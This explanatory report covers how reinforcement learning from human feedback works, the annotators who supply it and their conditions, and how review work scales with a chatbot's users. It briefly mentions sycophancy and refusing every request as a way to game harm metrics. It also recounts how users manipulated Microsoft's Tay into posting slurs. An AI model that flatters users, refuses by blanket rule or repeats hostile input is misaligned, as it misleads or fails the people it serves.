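# Human labour in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the cost of keeping a chatbot's values stable as its users multiply

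## How does human feedback shape a chatbot, and does the chatbot change as people use it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. Annotators, whom a developer pays to write, compare or grade model outputs, mark which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers first applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, to teach behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to specify. It became famous with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and the developers of most large chatbots have used some version of it since.

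### From continuing text to answering questions

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn the text so far into a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next fragment well across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this by comparing how two models continue the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that had only been pretrained, named George W. Bush, then went on to Jeb Bush, John McCain, a law on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and related training, named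 George W. Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

Most later work builds on a method from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this method to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The method has three steps after pretraining.

First, annotators wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the annotators themselves. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. Fine-tuning here is more training in next-word prediction, on a small and carefully chosen body of text, so the model learns to imitate the annotators' answers.

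A model can't learn from an example answer which other answers are worse, so in the second step annotators ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking saves labour because an annotator who orders four answers produces six preference comparisons, and one who orders nine produces 36. OpenAI then used these comparisons to train the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

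The third step is the reinforcement learning itself, which uses no new labels from annotators. The model answers prompts from another set of about 31,000, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model close to the version produced by the first step, because the reward model only imperfectly approximates people's judgments. With enough optimisation, the scores keep rising after people have stopped liking the answers. Even so, annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time.

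Training has since gained more stages. Lambert treats RLHF as one component of "post-training", alongside reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. He also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. A program can't check whether a refusal was tactful or a piece of advice unkind the way it can check a mathematical answer, so a person or another model still has to compare responses for such qualities.

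### What the reward model computes

The link between scores and human choices is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answer A the score rA and answer B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that about 73 of 100 annotators would pick A. With equal scores the probability is 0.5, and with a gap of 3 it is about 0.95. Only the gap affects the probability, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73.

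During training, the annotators' choices are known and the scores are not, so the developer adjusts the reward model's weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the formula. For each comparison, the training error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. In the example, the error is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

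A reward model should predict a probability because annotators disagree. Those who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed 72.6% of the time. The team also split its annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. On this rough comparison, a reward model predicts an annotator's choices about as well as another annotator would. It also costs little to run, so a few tens of thousands of ranked prompts can steer a model that will answer many more.

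### Where a person's time goes

Before people can write or rank answers, somebody has to write guidelines for them, which involves choices about values. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for each task, trained about 40 contractors to follow them and answered questions in a shared chat room. They put helpfulness to the user first during training, but asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They admit that they left the harder design decisions for later.

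At the start, annotators wrote prompts as well as answers, because customers seldom sent GPT-3 the kind of instruction the new model needed for training. They then compared answers. Alongside this, the annotators' work was checked, with a screening test for applicants and measurements of how often annotators agreed. After training, annotators tested the model for faults by grading its answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 7 and marked yes or no for problems such as invented facts, violent content and harmful advice.

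Reviewing live conversations is separate from the three steps. Once a chatbot has users, people may read some of their conversations with it to settle complaints, act on abusive accounts or find material for the next round of training. Of all these kinds of work, this is the one most obviously tied to the number of users. The others seem, at first sight, to be tied to training a model, however many people later talk to it.

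### Why a chat does not retrain the chatbot

Using a chatbot trained in the way described above does not change its weights. To answer a message, the chatbot only runs them on the text of the conversation. The model that comes out of reinforcement learning is, in Lambert's words, "often the final model served to the user". Until the developer installs an update, every user gets the same weights, so a million rude users would not make the chatbot rude to others. A chatbot can seem to learn within a conversation because each reply takes the earlier messages as input, but the effect lasts only as long as those messages remain in the input.

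Users do influence later models, but slowly and indirectly. Ouyang and colleagues note that steps two and three can be repeated. Annotators compare answers from the current best model, and the developer uses the comparisons to train a new reward model, then uses that to train a new chatbot. Many of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT. OpenAI removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from each user account and filtered the training prompts for personal information. Annotators, rather than customers, judged the answers, so a hostile customer with one account could have added up to 200 strange prompts but could not have rated the replies.

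A system can also learn from users' messages as they arrive, since the mathematics doesn't require a developer to work in batches like this. The standard cautionary tale about chatbots is about one that Microsoft built to learn from the public.

Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, for Americans aged 18 to 24. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and the company took it offline. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quotes the sales pitch, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people.

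How Tay learned is much less certain than the retellings suggest. Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020), in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, write that every new conversation went into a database on which the model retrained each time, and that a "repeat after me" feature added users' phrases to Tay's vocabulary. Microsoft's own account, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), confirms neither point. In it, the research head Peter Lee wrote that his team had expected the AI to improve through more interaction, and he blamed the failure on a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" on a vulnerability that he did not describe. An earlier company statement, which Ingram also quotes, said "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", which comes closer to blaming the learning. But a spokesperson told eWeek, in *Microsoft 'Deeply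 Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like parroting. Lee also wrote of "a lot of filtering", while Ingram concluded that the company had apparently not screened out racist labels or common expletives.

A chatbot that repeats whatever users tell it to repeat will post slurs within minutes without any change to its weights, and a decent word filter would catch many of them. A chatbot that retrains on its incoming messages has a worse problem, because one user's slurs can then appear in its replies to other users. Some of Tay's offensive messages were answers to questions, which simple repetition does not easily explain, though the public data Microsoft had trained it on might. It is safe to say that Microsoft meant Tay to learn from its users and that hostile users got vile output from it within hours, but it is unclear how much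 of that output came from learning. Either way, Tay is poor evidence about a chatbot whose weights don't change between releases.

### How behaviour can change all the same

Fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour. What users see can still change by four routes, which differ in how far the developer controls them:

- The mix of users and questions changes (a distribution shift), and the same model meets more of the requests that it handles badly.
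- Stored memories of earlier chats, or one very long conversation, feed the model text unlike anything in its training or testing.
- The developer rewrites the standing instructions that precede every conversation, or alters the filters on messages and replies.
- The developer retrains or replaces the model, and the new weights bring different faults.

A chatbot's overall failure rate can rise while its weights stay the same, because the mix of messages it receives can change. For example, suppose a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary messages and 2% of messages about a delicate subject. If the delicate subject makes up 1% of traffic, the overall failure rate is about 0.12%. If its share rises to 10%, the overall rate more than doubles, to 0.29%.

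### What "stable values" can mean

Nobody can read a chatbot's values from its weights, so a usable definition of stable values has to rely on behaviour. By this definition, a chatbot's values are stable if the rates of specified unwanted behaviours stay within set limits across users, over time and between versions of the model. The failure rate is the share of messages or conversations in which the behaviour occurs. Ouyang and colleagues made an early measurement of this kind using yes-or-no flags. On tasks where the answer should have contained only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. If OpenAI had set a limit of 25%, InstructGPT would have passed and GPT-3 would have failed.

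This definition leaves out a good deal, including a model's motives. A model that behaves well for bad reasons counts as stable for as long as it behaves well. Ouyang and colleagues call the model "a big black box" whose beliefs they cannot infer, so they measured whether its statements were true instead of whether it was honest.

Failure rates could hold steady even if many users would reject the list of faults being measured. By the team's account, the training fitted InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, mostly its annotators and researchers, and not to broader "human values". The list can also reward the wrong behaviour, because a model that refused every request would produce no violent content or harmful advice. OpenAI's flags partly guarded against this, since one marked answers that failed to carry out the instruction.

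Harm is harder to count than behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how the user would use the text. Toxic text may hurt someone if it comes from a public chatbot, but may also help an engineer train a toxicity detector. The team replaced the question with narrower flags, which are easier to apply, but several of the faults they covered appeared too rarely in the test prompts to show differences between the models. To check whether a rare fault stays within a set limit, people have to review enough answers to find it.

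A failure rate also doesn't show how many failures occur in total. If a chatbot fails once in every 10,000 messages, a service with a million messages a day produces 100 failures daily and a service with a hundred million produces 10,000, but the two are equally stable by this definition.

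## How much human work goes into the feedback, and who does it?

The most exact public figures on human feedback date from 2022 and 2023, when developers still described their data collection in research papers. The industry that supplies annotators has since grown to billions of dollars in revenue, but developers have mostly stopped saying how much of that work goes into their chatbots. Outsiders learn about the human work behind current models largely from job advertisements, leaked documents and the workers themselves.

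### The published counts

For InstructGPT in 2022, about 40 contractors ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts. Their rankings contain roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million preference comparisons (an illustrative calculation that ignores ties). *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what the developers of six model families have disclosed, places 53% of these annotators in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States. Three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a university degree. Over 96% of the text in the dataset was in English, according to Ouyang and colleagues.

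In the same year, Anthropic published about 166,000 comparisons from the research that led to its chatbot Claude. Its annotators chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Anthropic recruited most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and did not screen them for agreement with one another. As Chalkidis notes, the company mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit".

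Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) gives a much larger count of 1,418,091 comparisons, on conversations that averaged almost four turns. Annotators also wrote 27,540 example prompts and answers, which Meta found was enough. When Meta inspected 180 examples, the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the handwritten ones, so it made sense to spend more of the annotators' time on comparisons. The reward model's accuracy kept improving with more comparisons and had not levelled off by the end.

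Meta received the comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chatbot as they came in. Each version answered differently from the one before, so a reward model trained only on older answers could quickly become less accurate. Annotators therefore had to compare answers from the latest version before the next round of training.

How long this takes depends on what the annotators have to read. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared pairs of long research reports, reading both in full before choosing one. The researchers suggested 10 to 15 minutes for each pair and flagged any judgment that took less than three. Chat replies are shorter. If each of Meta's comparisons took five minutes, an assumption for illustration, the whole set would have taken about 118,000 hours, or a year's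 full-time work for about 60 people.

### What developers disclose now

No comparable estimate is possible for the latest models. Chalkidis went through the documentation of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4 in 2025, and found that most of the detail came from the early papers. OpenAI reported collecting additional comparisons for GPT-4 but gave no number and no information about the annotators. For Gemini, Gemma and Qwen, he found no figures for the volume of human preference data. In its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic describes the kinds of work it buys through "data work platforms", including choosing between outputs, grading them and trying to provoke unsafe behaviour, but doesn't say how much it buys.

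Chalkidis suspects that developers' silence hides human labour. Commercial secrecy would also explain it, and a developer that publishes nothing may have cut its human work or increased it. The mix of human and model-generated data has certainly changed. Meta wrote of Llama 3 that "most of our training data is model-generated", and its description of Llama 4 mentions both human data from vendors and synthetic data, without proportions. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data together with the methods it used to collect them.

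Lambert describes how developers buy data. The developer and a vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor delivers weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. A small contract costs about $500,000. The developer expects to throw away much of the early data while both sides work out what they want, and hopes that by the fourth or fifth week the new data will visibly improve the model. Demand for coding and mathematics is so high that buyers must book annotators weeks ahead. Lambert thinks it likely that developers have spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model. If so, even a complete set of invoices would overstate the work behind a chatbot's behaviour.

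### The annotation companies and their workers

The best-known vendors are Surge AI, Scale AI and Mercor. Surge had about 110 employees in 2025 but had reportedly contracted with more than a million annotators. Scale AI, which supplied some of the InstructGPT contractors, runs the work platforms Outlier and Remotasks. Mercor recruits professionals for AI training. Its annualised gross revenue was roughly $2 billion by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier, according to the Turkish news site Bianet.

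Headcounts like Surge's include people who may have no work in a given week, so figures for single projects are more informative. The trade site AI Productivity puts a Mercor project called "Musen" at roughly 5,000 people. A Guardian report, excerpted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, describes thousands of people who work for Google through the contractor GlobalLogic, rating and moderating the output of its AI products, including the chatbot Gemini.

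Vendors report much higher pay than the main survey of workers does. Mercor told CBS News, in *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, that its AI training jobs pay an average of $105 an hour. One listing offered up to $350 an hour for expertise in psychiatry, while "generalists" who check AI search results for errors could earn $50. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, found median pay of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which works out to $22,620 a year.

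Both sets of figures could be accurate, because Mercor recruits many specialists, while the union's respondents include people who rate search results for Google through contractors. The survey is also small, and the union that helped conduct it campaigns on the issue. But hourly rates don't account for unpaid time. Of those surveyed, 26% spent more than eight hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who works 29 hours at $15 an hour and waits another eight hours unpaid earns about $11.76 an hour overall. Workers on higher rates can also run short of paid work. A communications specialist whom Bianet calls Victoria billed 20 hours a week until her project's workforce tripled. Over her last two weeks, she billed three hours in total.

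The work has moved from general comparisons towards expert tasks. CBS News lists litigators, doctors, air traffic controllers and improv actors among the people AI companies want. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* excerpts Josh Dzieza's reporting on a project in which hundreds of people wrote prompts, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. Writing such a checklist, or rubric, makes better use of an expert's time than choosing the better of two existing answers, because people or models can then use it to grade any number of later answers to the same prompt.

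Developers need experts partly because ordinary annotators can no longer find the models' mistakes in many fields. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* that even experts paid to teach models new things find the models much harder to stump. Dzieza, in a passage that Longreads quotes, expects each gig to last only until machines can mimic the skill it requires, even if the total number of data workers rises.

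### Project Lily

In September 2026 Cox (2026), drawing on leaked documents, reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* for the technology site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and grade possible answers. He had seen instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and some of the prompts. The documents do not identify the model in training, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*.

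A reviewer picks a task from a dashboard, reads what the user wrote and summarises what the user seems to want. The reviewer then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a second-hand account of the investigation, gives the rating scale as one to seven, which is also the scale InstructGPT's annotators used for overall quality. According to one guide, answers should show an understanding of the user's intent, give accurate help and read as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Reviewers are also meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users or agree with them), stop it presenting itself as human, and cut down on emojis and "AI-speak".

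The dashboard hides usernames but sometimes shows a "user memories summary" of what the person has used ChatGPT for, which can include where they live. OpenAI told Cox that conversations first pass through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information such as names, addresses and phone numbers. OpenAI says the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references. Under the guides, reviewers must escalate any task that contains personal information, so OpenAI evidently expects some to get through.

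IBTimes Australia reports that OpenAI did not directly answer when asked whether it had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts. After publication, OpenAI pointed to a page on its website that says people may review content to "improve model performance". The setting that makes chats eligible for review is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts and off for business and education accounts. Turning it off doesn't protect earlier conversations. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve Claude, but only for users who have turned on a setting that allows it. The Insider adds that Anthropic removes account identifiers first.

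Some people knowingly sell their chats. A Mercor listing, *ChatGPT Power User*, offers a one-time payment of $100 to anyone who links their personal ChatGPT history. The research organisation that receives the history keeps whatever they shared, even if they later withdraw.

Project Lily is separate from OpenAI's review of conversations in which its systems detect a user planning to hurt someone. Like the InstructGPT work, Project Lily is meant to improve later answers, but it uses real conversations instead of prompts from people trying out an early model. The reporting doesn't establish how many conversations the contractors read or whether the project grows with ChatGPT's audience of more than 900 million.

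### Skill and values in the same budget

If Mercor passed on all of its $2 billion in revenue to workers at its stated average of $105 an hour, it would be buying about 19 million hours a year, some 160 times the illustrative figure for Llama 2. But much of this work teaches models new skills, such as drafting a contract or finding the error in a proof, so the vendors' revenue is a poor measure of what it costs to make chatbots behave well. A model can become far better at both tasks without any change in how it responds to a distressed user or a request for help with a crime.

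Some jobs are plainly about values. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account by someone from the television industry, describes grading conversations from 1 to 5 against a "bible" of how the assistant should respond. Users had asked the assistant whether their feelings were justified and whether they were lovable. Other jobs mix skill and values. The psychiatry listing CBS News found requires clinical scenarios and grading against evidence-based standards. A psychiatrist doing this work teaches the model both medical facts and how to speak to someone who is ill. A low mark on Project Lily could likewise be for flattery or a factual mistake.

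The early datasets come closest to separating feedback on skill from feedback on values. Both Anthropic and Meta collected comparisons about helpfulness separately from those about safety. *Llama 2* lists 122,387 helpfulness comparisons and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's data, so about 26% were about avoiding harm. That percentage counts judgments in one early dataset and does not measure hours or money. The split between helpfulness and safety also does not match the one between skill and values, since a helpful answer may need tact as well as knowledge.

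Meta's results show how blurred the boundary is. Annotators preferred a safe answer to an unsafe one in only 18% of its safety comparisons. Both answers were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%, so annotators were usually judging something finer than whether the model should refuse. Meta also trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness and tested each on both kinds of comparison. The safety model predicted 64.5% of the safety choices but only 56.2% of the helpfulness choices, where guessing would get 50%. The helpfulness model, whose training included some safety data, did about equally well on both, at 62.8% for safety and 63.2% for helpfulness.

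No published account appears to divide a developer's spending on human data between skills and values. Lambert gives contract prices without such a split, and the model reports in Chalkidis's survey don't include the data volumes needed to calculate one. The share spent on values could be small even while total spending grows quickly, or it could be growing too.

### How working conditions affect the judgments

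Many of the workers' complaints should also concern a developer who cares only about the quality of the data. Time limits are the most obvious example. In the Communications Workers of America survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The Guardian's report on GlobalLogic describes a worker who had ten minutes for each of dozens of tasks a day and suffered panic attacks. In Victoria's case, the client cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. By contrast, the researchers who compared long reports treated very fast answers as suspect.

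None of these accounts measures how many wrong labels the pressure produces. But Meta found that example answers from different platforms and vendors could lead to "markedly different" model performance, so *Llama 2* stresses checking purchased data. A developer that buys labels through a vendor may know little about the conditions in which people produced them, and workers often don't know which developer they are working for.

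Projects can also end without warning. Deniz, a consultant for the Russian company Yandex, told Bianet that he and about 30 colleagues learned by email that the project he had worked on for two years was over. Mercor states in its listing that projects may be "concluded early". *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes another passage from Dzieza's reporting, in which workers hear about new tasks at 7 p.m. and one asks how long the tasks will last, so as to know "whether I can sleep or not". They get no answer and trade tips for staying awake.

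Replacing annotators need not ruin the feedback. InstructGPT's reward models were only about three percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferences of annotators they hadn't been trained on, though those annotators worked on the same project under the same written instructions. Experience matters more when the instructions are unsettled, because annotators then rely on their memory of earlier rulings. A Project Lily contractor said that the guidelines changed often and sometimes contradicted one another, and Victoria's team leaders rarely answered questions about shifting rules. Replacing annotators midway through such a project could change what counts as a good answer without anyone deciding to change it.

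Safety work is especially hard on annotators because they have to read what the chatbot should not write. At least one answer was unsafe in 53% of Meta's safety comparisons, and Anthropic asked its annotators to provoke harmful replies and pick the worse one. OpenAI engaged Kenyan workers through the outsourcing company Sama to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, which were used to train a classifier to detect such text. Their case became widely known in 2023. In April 2026 Scale AI agreed to a $12.5 million settlement over claims that included unpaid waiting time and psychological harm from disturbing content, according to Bianet. Only 23% of the workers in the union's survey had health insurance from their employer. If experienced annotators leave because of the material, the developer loses the people best at judging it.

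Even rested and well-trained annotators disagree, especially when two answers are close in quality. Meta's safety reward model matched the annotator's choice 94% of the time when the annotator had called one answer "significantly better", but only 55% of the time when the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. Anthropic left out comparisons with the weakest preferences. Another remedy is to have several people judge each comparison, which multiplies the labour. Suppose each annotator independently picks the better answer with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators would mean that p is about 0.84. A majority of three would then be right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 93%.

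This calculation is an illustration that assumes a better answer exists and annotators miss it by accident. Extra votes are worth paying for when errors come from haste or inattention. If annotators disagree about how blunt a chatbot should be with a grieving person, a larger panel gives a steadier estimate of what most of that panel prefers, but the developer still has to decide whose preference to follow.

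## Does the work grow in step with the number of users?

ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to OpenAI announcements listed in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). If the human work behind the chatbot had to grow in proportion to its users, OpenAI would now need twelve times as many people as in 2023 to keep its failure rates the same.

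Most of the work doesn't have to grow in step with the number of users. Training a release takes the same labour however many people use it. The sample needed to measure how often the release fails barely depends on the number of users. The work of repairing new kinds of failure depends on how varied the use is, and variety probably grows more slowly than the number of users. Only the cases that a person must handle individually should grow roughly in proportion to users, and a developer has a good deal of control over how many cases need this.

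### Training a release

OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, and that number did not depend on how many people later used the model. Every user gets the same weights, so the labour per user falls as the number of users grows. The illustrative 118,000 hours of comparisons behind Llama 2 come to about four seconds of human judgment per person for 100 million users, and about a third of a second for 1.2 billion.

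Feedback budgets may still rise with the number of users, because a company with more customers has more money and may release models more often or buy more feedback for each one. But those are choices about quality and speed. A small competitor that wanted the same quality by the same method would need as many comparisons as the market leader, with far fewer users to pay for them.

### Measuring a failure rate

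Suppose people check n randomly chosen messages from a chatbot whose true failure rate is r. On average they will find nr failures. The count varies by chance from one sample to the next, and for rare failures its standard deviation, the usual measure of that variation, is about √(nr). As a fraction of the expected count, the typical error e is therefore

e ≈ √(nr) / (nr) = 1 / √(nr)

and solving for the sample size gives

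n ≈ 1 / (e²r)

The number of users doesn't appear in the formula. What matters is how many failures the sample contains: about 100 for an error of 10%, or 400 for an error of 5%. If the failure rate is 10 in 100,000, it takes about a million messages to find 100 failures. A million is enough for a service with 100 million users and for one with 1.2 billion, provided that the sample is random and small next to the total traffic. Opinion polls work the same way, which is why a poll of a large country needs hardly more respondents than a poll of a small one. (An error of 10% here means that the estimate lands within 10% of the true rate about two times in three. To get that close 95% of the time takes nearly four million messages.)

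Rates this low occur in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 10 in 100,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The chatbot's failures in answering these messages would be rarer still, because it answers many of them well. If it handled one in ten badly, the failure rate would be 1 in 100,000 and the sample would have to be ten million.

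At a minute each, a million messages would take about 16,700 hours to read, or a year's work for eight people. A developer can save most of that time by using a classifier to pick out likely cases. If the classifier correctly sorts 99% of real cases and 99% of harmless messages, then in a million messages with 100 real cases, it would flag 99 of them along with 9,999 harmless messages. People could read all the flagged messages in about 170 hours, though about 99 in every 100 would be false alarms. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in its own measurements and accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. The classifier would also miss one real case among the roughly 990,000 messages it didn't flag, so people have to read some of those messages to find out how often it misses things.

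A larger sample doesn't resolve disagreement about what counts as a failure. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether answers to distressed users were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, close to the rate among InstructGPT's annotators. With a million messages, a developer could measure very precisely how often one panel of clinicians objects, but a different panel might still give a noticeably different rate.

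A growing audience does make measurement more expensive in two situations. The first is when the developer wants the limits to hold for each group of users, as the definition of stable values requires, and not just on average. Each group then needs its own sample. Measuring the same rate with the same precision in all 24 official languages of the European Union would take 24 million messages, with as many in Maltese as in German.

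The sample also has to grow with traffic when the limit is a number of failures instead of a rate. If a developer will tolerate 1,000 failures a day and its traffic grows twelvefold, its failure rate has to fall to a twelfth of what it was. By the formula, checking that lower rate takes a sample twelve times as large. A developer that promises society a constant amount of harm therefore can't keep its measurement budget flat, as it could if it promised its users a constant failure rate.

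### Repairing new kinds of failure

After finding a failure, someone has to decide what the chatbot should have done, write that down and collect examples for the next round of training. One repair can fix thousands of similar mistakes, so the labour depends more on how many kinds of failure turn up than on how often each one happens.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they catalogue the species in a forest. At first, nearly every animal they catch belongs to a species they haven't recorded. Later, most catches are repeats, and a plot of species found against animals caught flattens out. If a conversation has probability pᵢ of showing failure kind i, the expected number of kinds seen after n conversations is

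D(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Each term in the sum is the chance that one kind has appeared at least once. As the number of conversations grows, that chance rises towards 1 more and more slowly. Doubling the number of conversations therefore less than doubles the expected number of kinds, as long as at least one kind could have appeared in the first half.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has 10 kinds of failure that each occur once in 1,000 conversations, 100 that occur once in 100,000 and 1,000 that occur once in ten million. About 83 kinds would have appeared after 100,000 conversations, and about 742 after ten million. A hundredfold increase in conversations would therefore bring a ninefold increase in repairs. The undiscovered kinds would also be rarer, and the chance of the next conversation revealing one would fall from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 27,000.

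A developer could check where it is on its own curve by using a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate. Under this rule, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly the share of failures so far that are the only example of their kind. If 30 of the 1,000 failures that reviewers have logged are one-offs, about 3% of the next failures should be of a new kind. No developer appears to have published such a count, so the claim that repair work grows more slowly than the number of users is based on the shape of the curve, not on data from a chatbot.

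Growth also makes rare failures harder to ignore. A developer might reasonably leave a type of failure unfixed if it occurs once every ten days, but not if traffic grows a hundredfold and it occurs ten times a day.

The bigger weakness in the ecological comparison is that the curve flattens only while the forest stays the same. New users tend to differ from earlier ones, and existing users find new things to do. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* that people first used it mostly for writing and coding, but over the past year had moved on to looking up people, places and products, and to questions about money and health. Health questions can lead to failures, such as a tactless answer about a tumour, that hardly arise when people ask for help with spreadsheets.

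New products can have this effect even without any new users. OpenAI now offers agents called dots, which act without waiting for a prompt. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), a dot can watch a user's email and calendar, sign in to websites with the user's permission and pay for purchases that the user confirms. Annotators who have spent years judging written replies have never had to decide when an assistant should interrupt someone about an unread email, so almost no types of failure in such decisions have been identified yet.

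### Why variety can matter more than headcount

A million more users who resemble the existing ones will mostly run into failures that the developer already knows about. But ten thousand users who write in a language that nobody on the team reads may run into failures that the team can't recognise. So may users from a younger age group, or from a country where people expect doctors to be more or less blunt. For these users, the developer needs new judgments from people qualified to make them.

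Developers typically collected early feedback from fewer than 100 crowdworkers, according to a review by Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), *Personalisation within bounds*. Five contractors supplied half of one OpenAI dataset, and roughly 20 workers supplied 80% of one from Anthropic. Kirk and colleagues call this a "tyranny of the crowdworker" and describe the workers as mainly based in the United States. InstructGPT's workforce may be an exception, since only about 17% of the annotators who answered OpenAI's survey were American, but the data they worked on was almost all in English. The review is more than three years old, and developers now disclose too little for anyone to repeat it on current models.

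Hiring more people from the same pool would probably do little about this, since InstructGPT's reward models worked nearly as well for new annotators as for those whose judgements they were trained on. A 41st contractor might have changed more if they had come from a group that OpenAI hadn't recruited.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt give a philosophical argument for recruiting such people. They hold that evaluators' social position shapes what they notice, and that comparing several viewpoints exposes blind spots in each. In one of their examples, primatologists' accounts of social hierarchy concentrated on males until more women entered the field and noticed how active the females were. They add that no single evaluator has to be balanced, because several people with clear standpoints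 can together produce a balanced result.

They offer analogies and no measurements of chatbots, and the argument is stronger for some failures than for others. Once somebody had pointed out what the females were doing, primatologists of either sex could see it. A chatbot's factual blind spots may be just as easy to see once someone points them out. But when people in two countries disagree about whether a chatbot should encourage a young woman to defy her parents, a more diverse panel only makes the disagreement visible. Kirk and colleagues suspect that no single set of preferences could suit everyone, and propose that users adjust the chatbot to their own values within limits set by governments and developers. Annotators would then not have to rule on many matters of taste, though somebody would still have to decide the limits in each country.

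Variety may add less work than all this suggests if judgments made in one language carry over to others. OpenAI has some evidence that they do. In September 2024 it released a new version of the classifier it uses to detect harmful text and images, and reported that accuracy improved in 98% of the languages it tested. The new version did better in Polish, Vietnamese and Indonesian, among others, than the old one did in English. But these are the company's own tests, and the classifier sorts content into broad categories such as harassment and violence. Deciding whether a reply sounds cold to a grieving Vietnamese speaker is a subtler judgment and might not transfer as well.

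Serving a wider variety of users doesn't always require a large workforce. OpenAI drew on a network of nearly 300 clinicians with experience in 60 countries for its work on sensitive conversations. For a new group of users, a developer often needs a few people with the right background, though they may be harder to find than a thousand generalists.

### The cases that need a person

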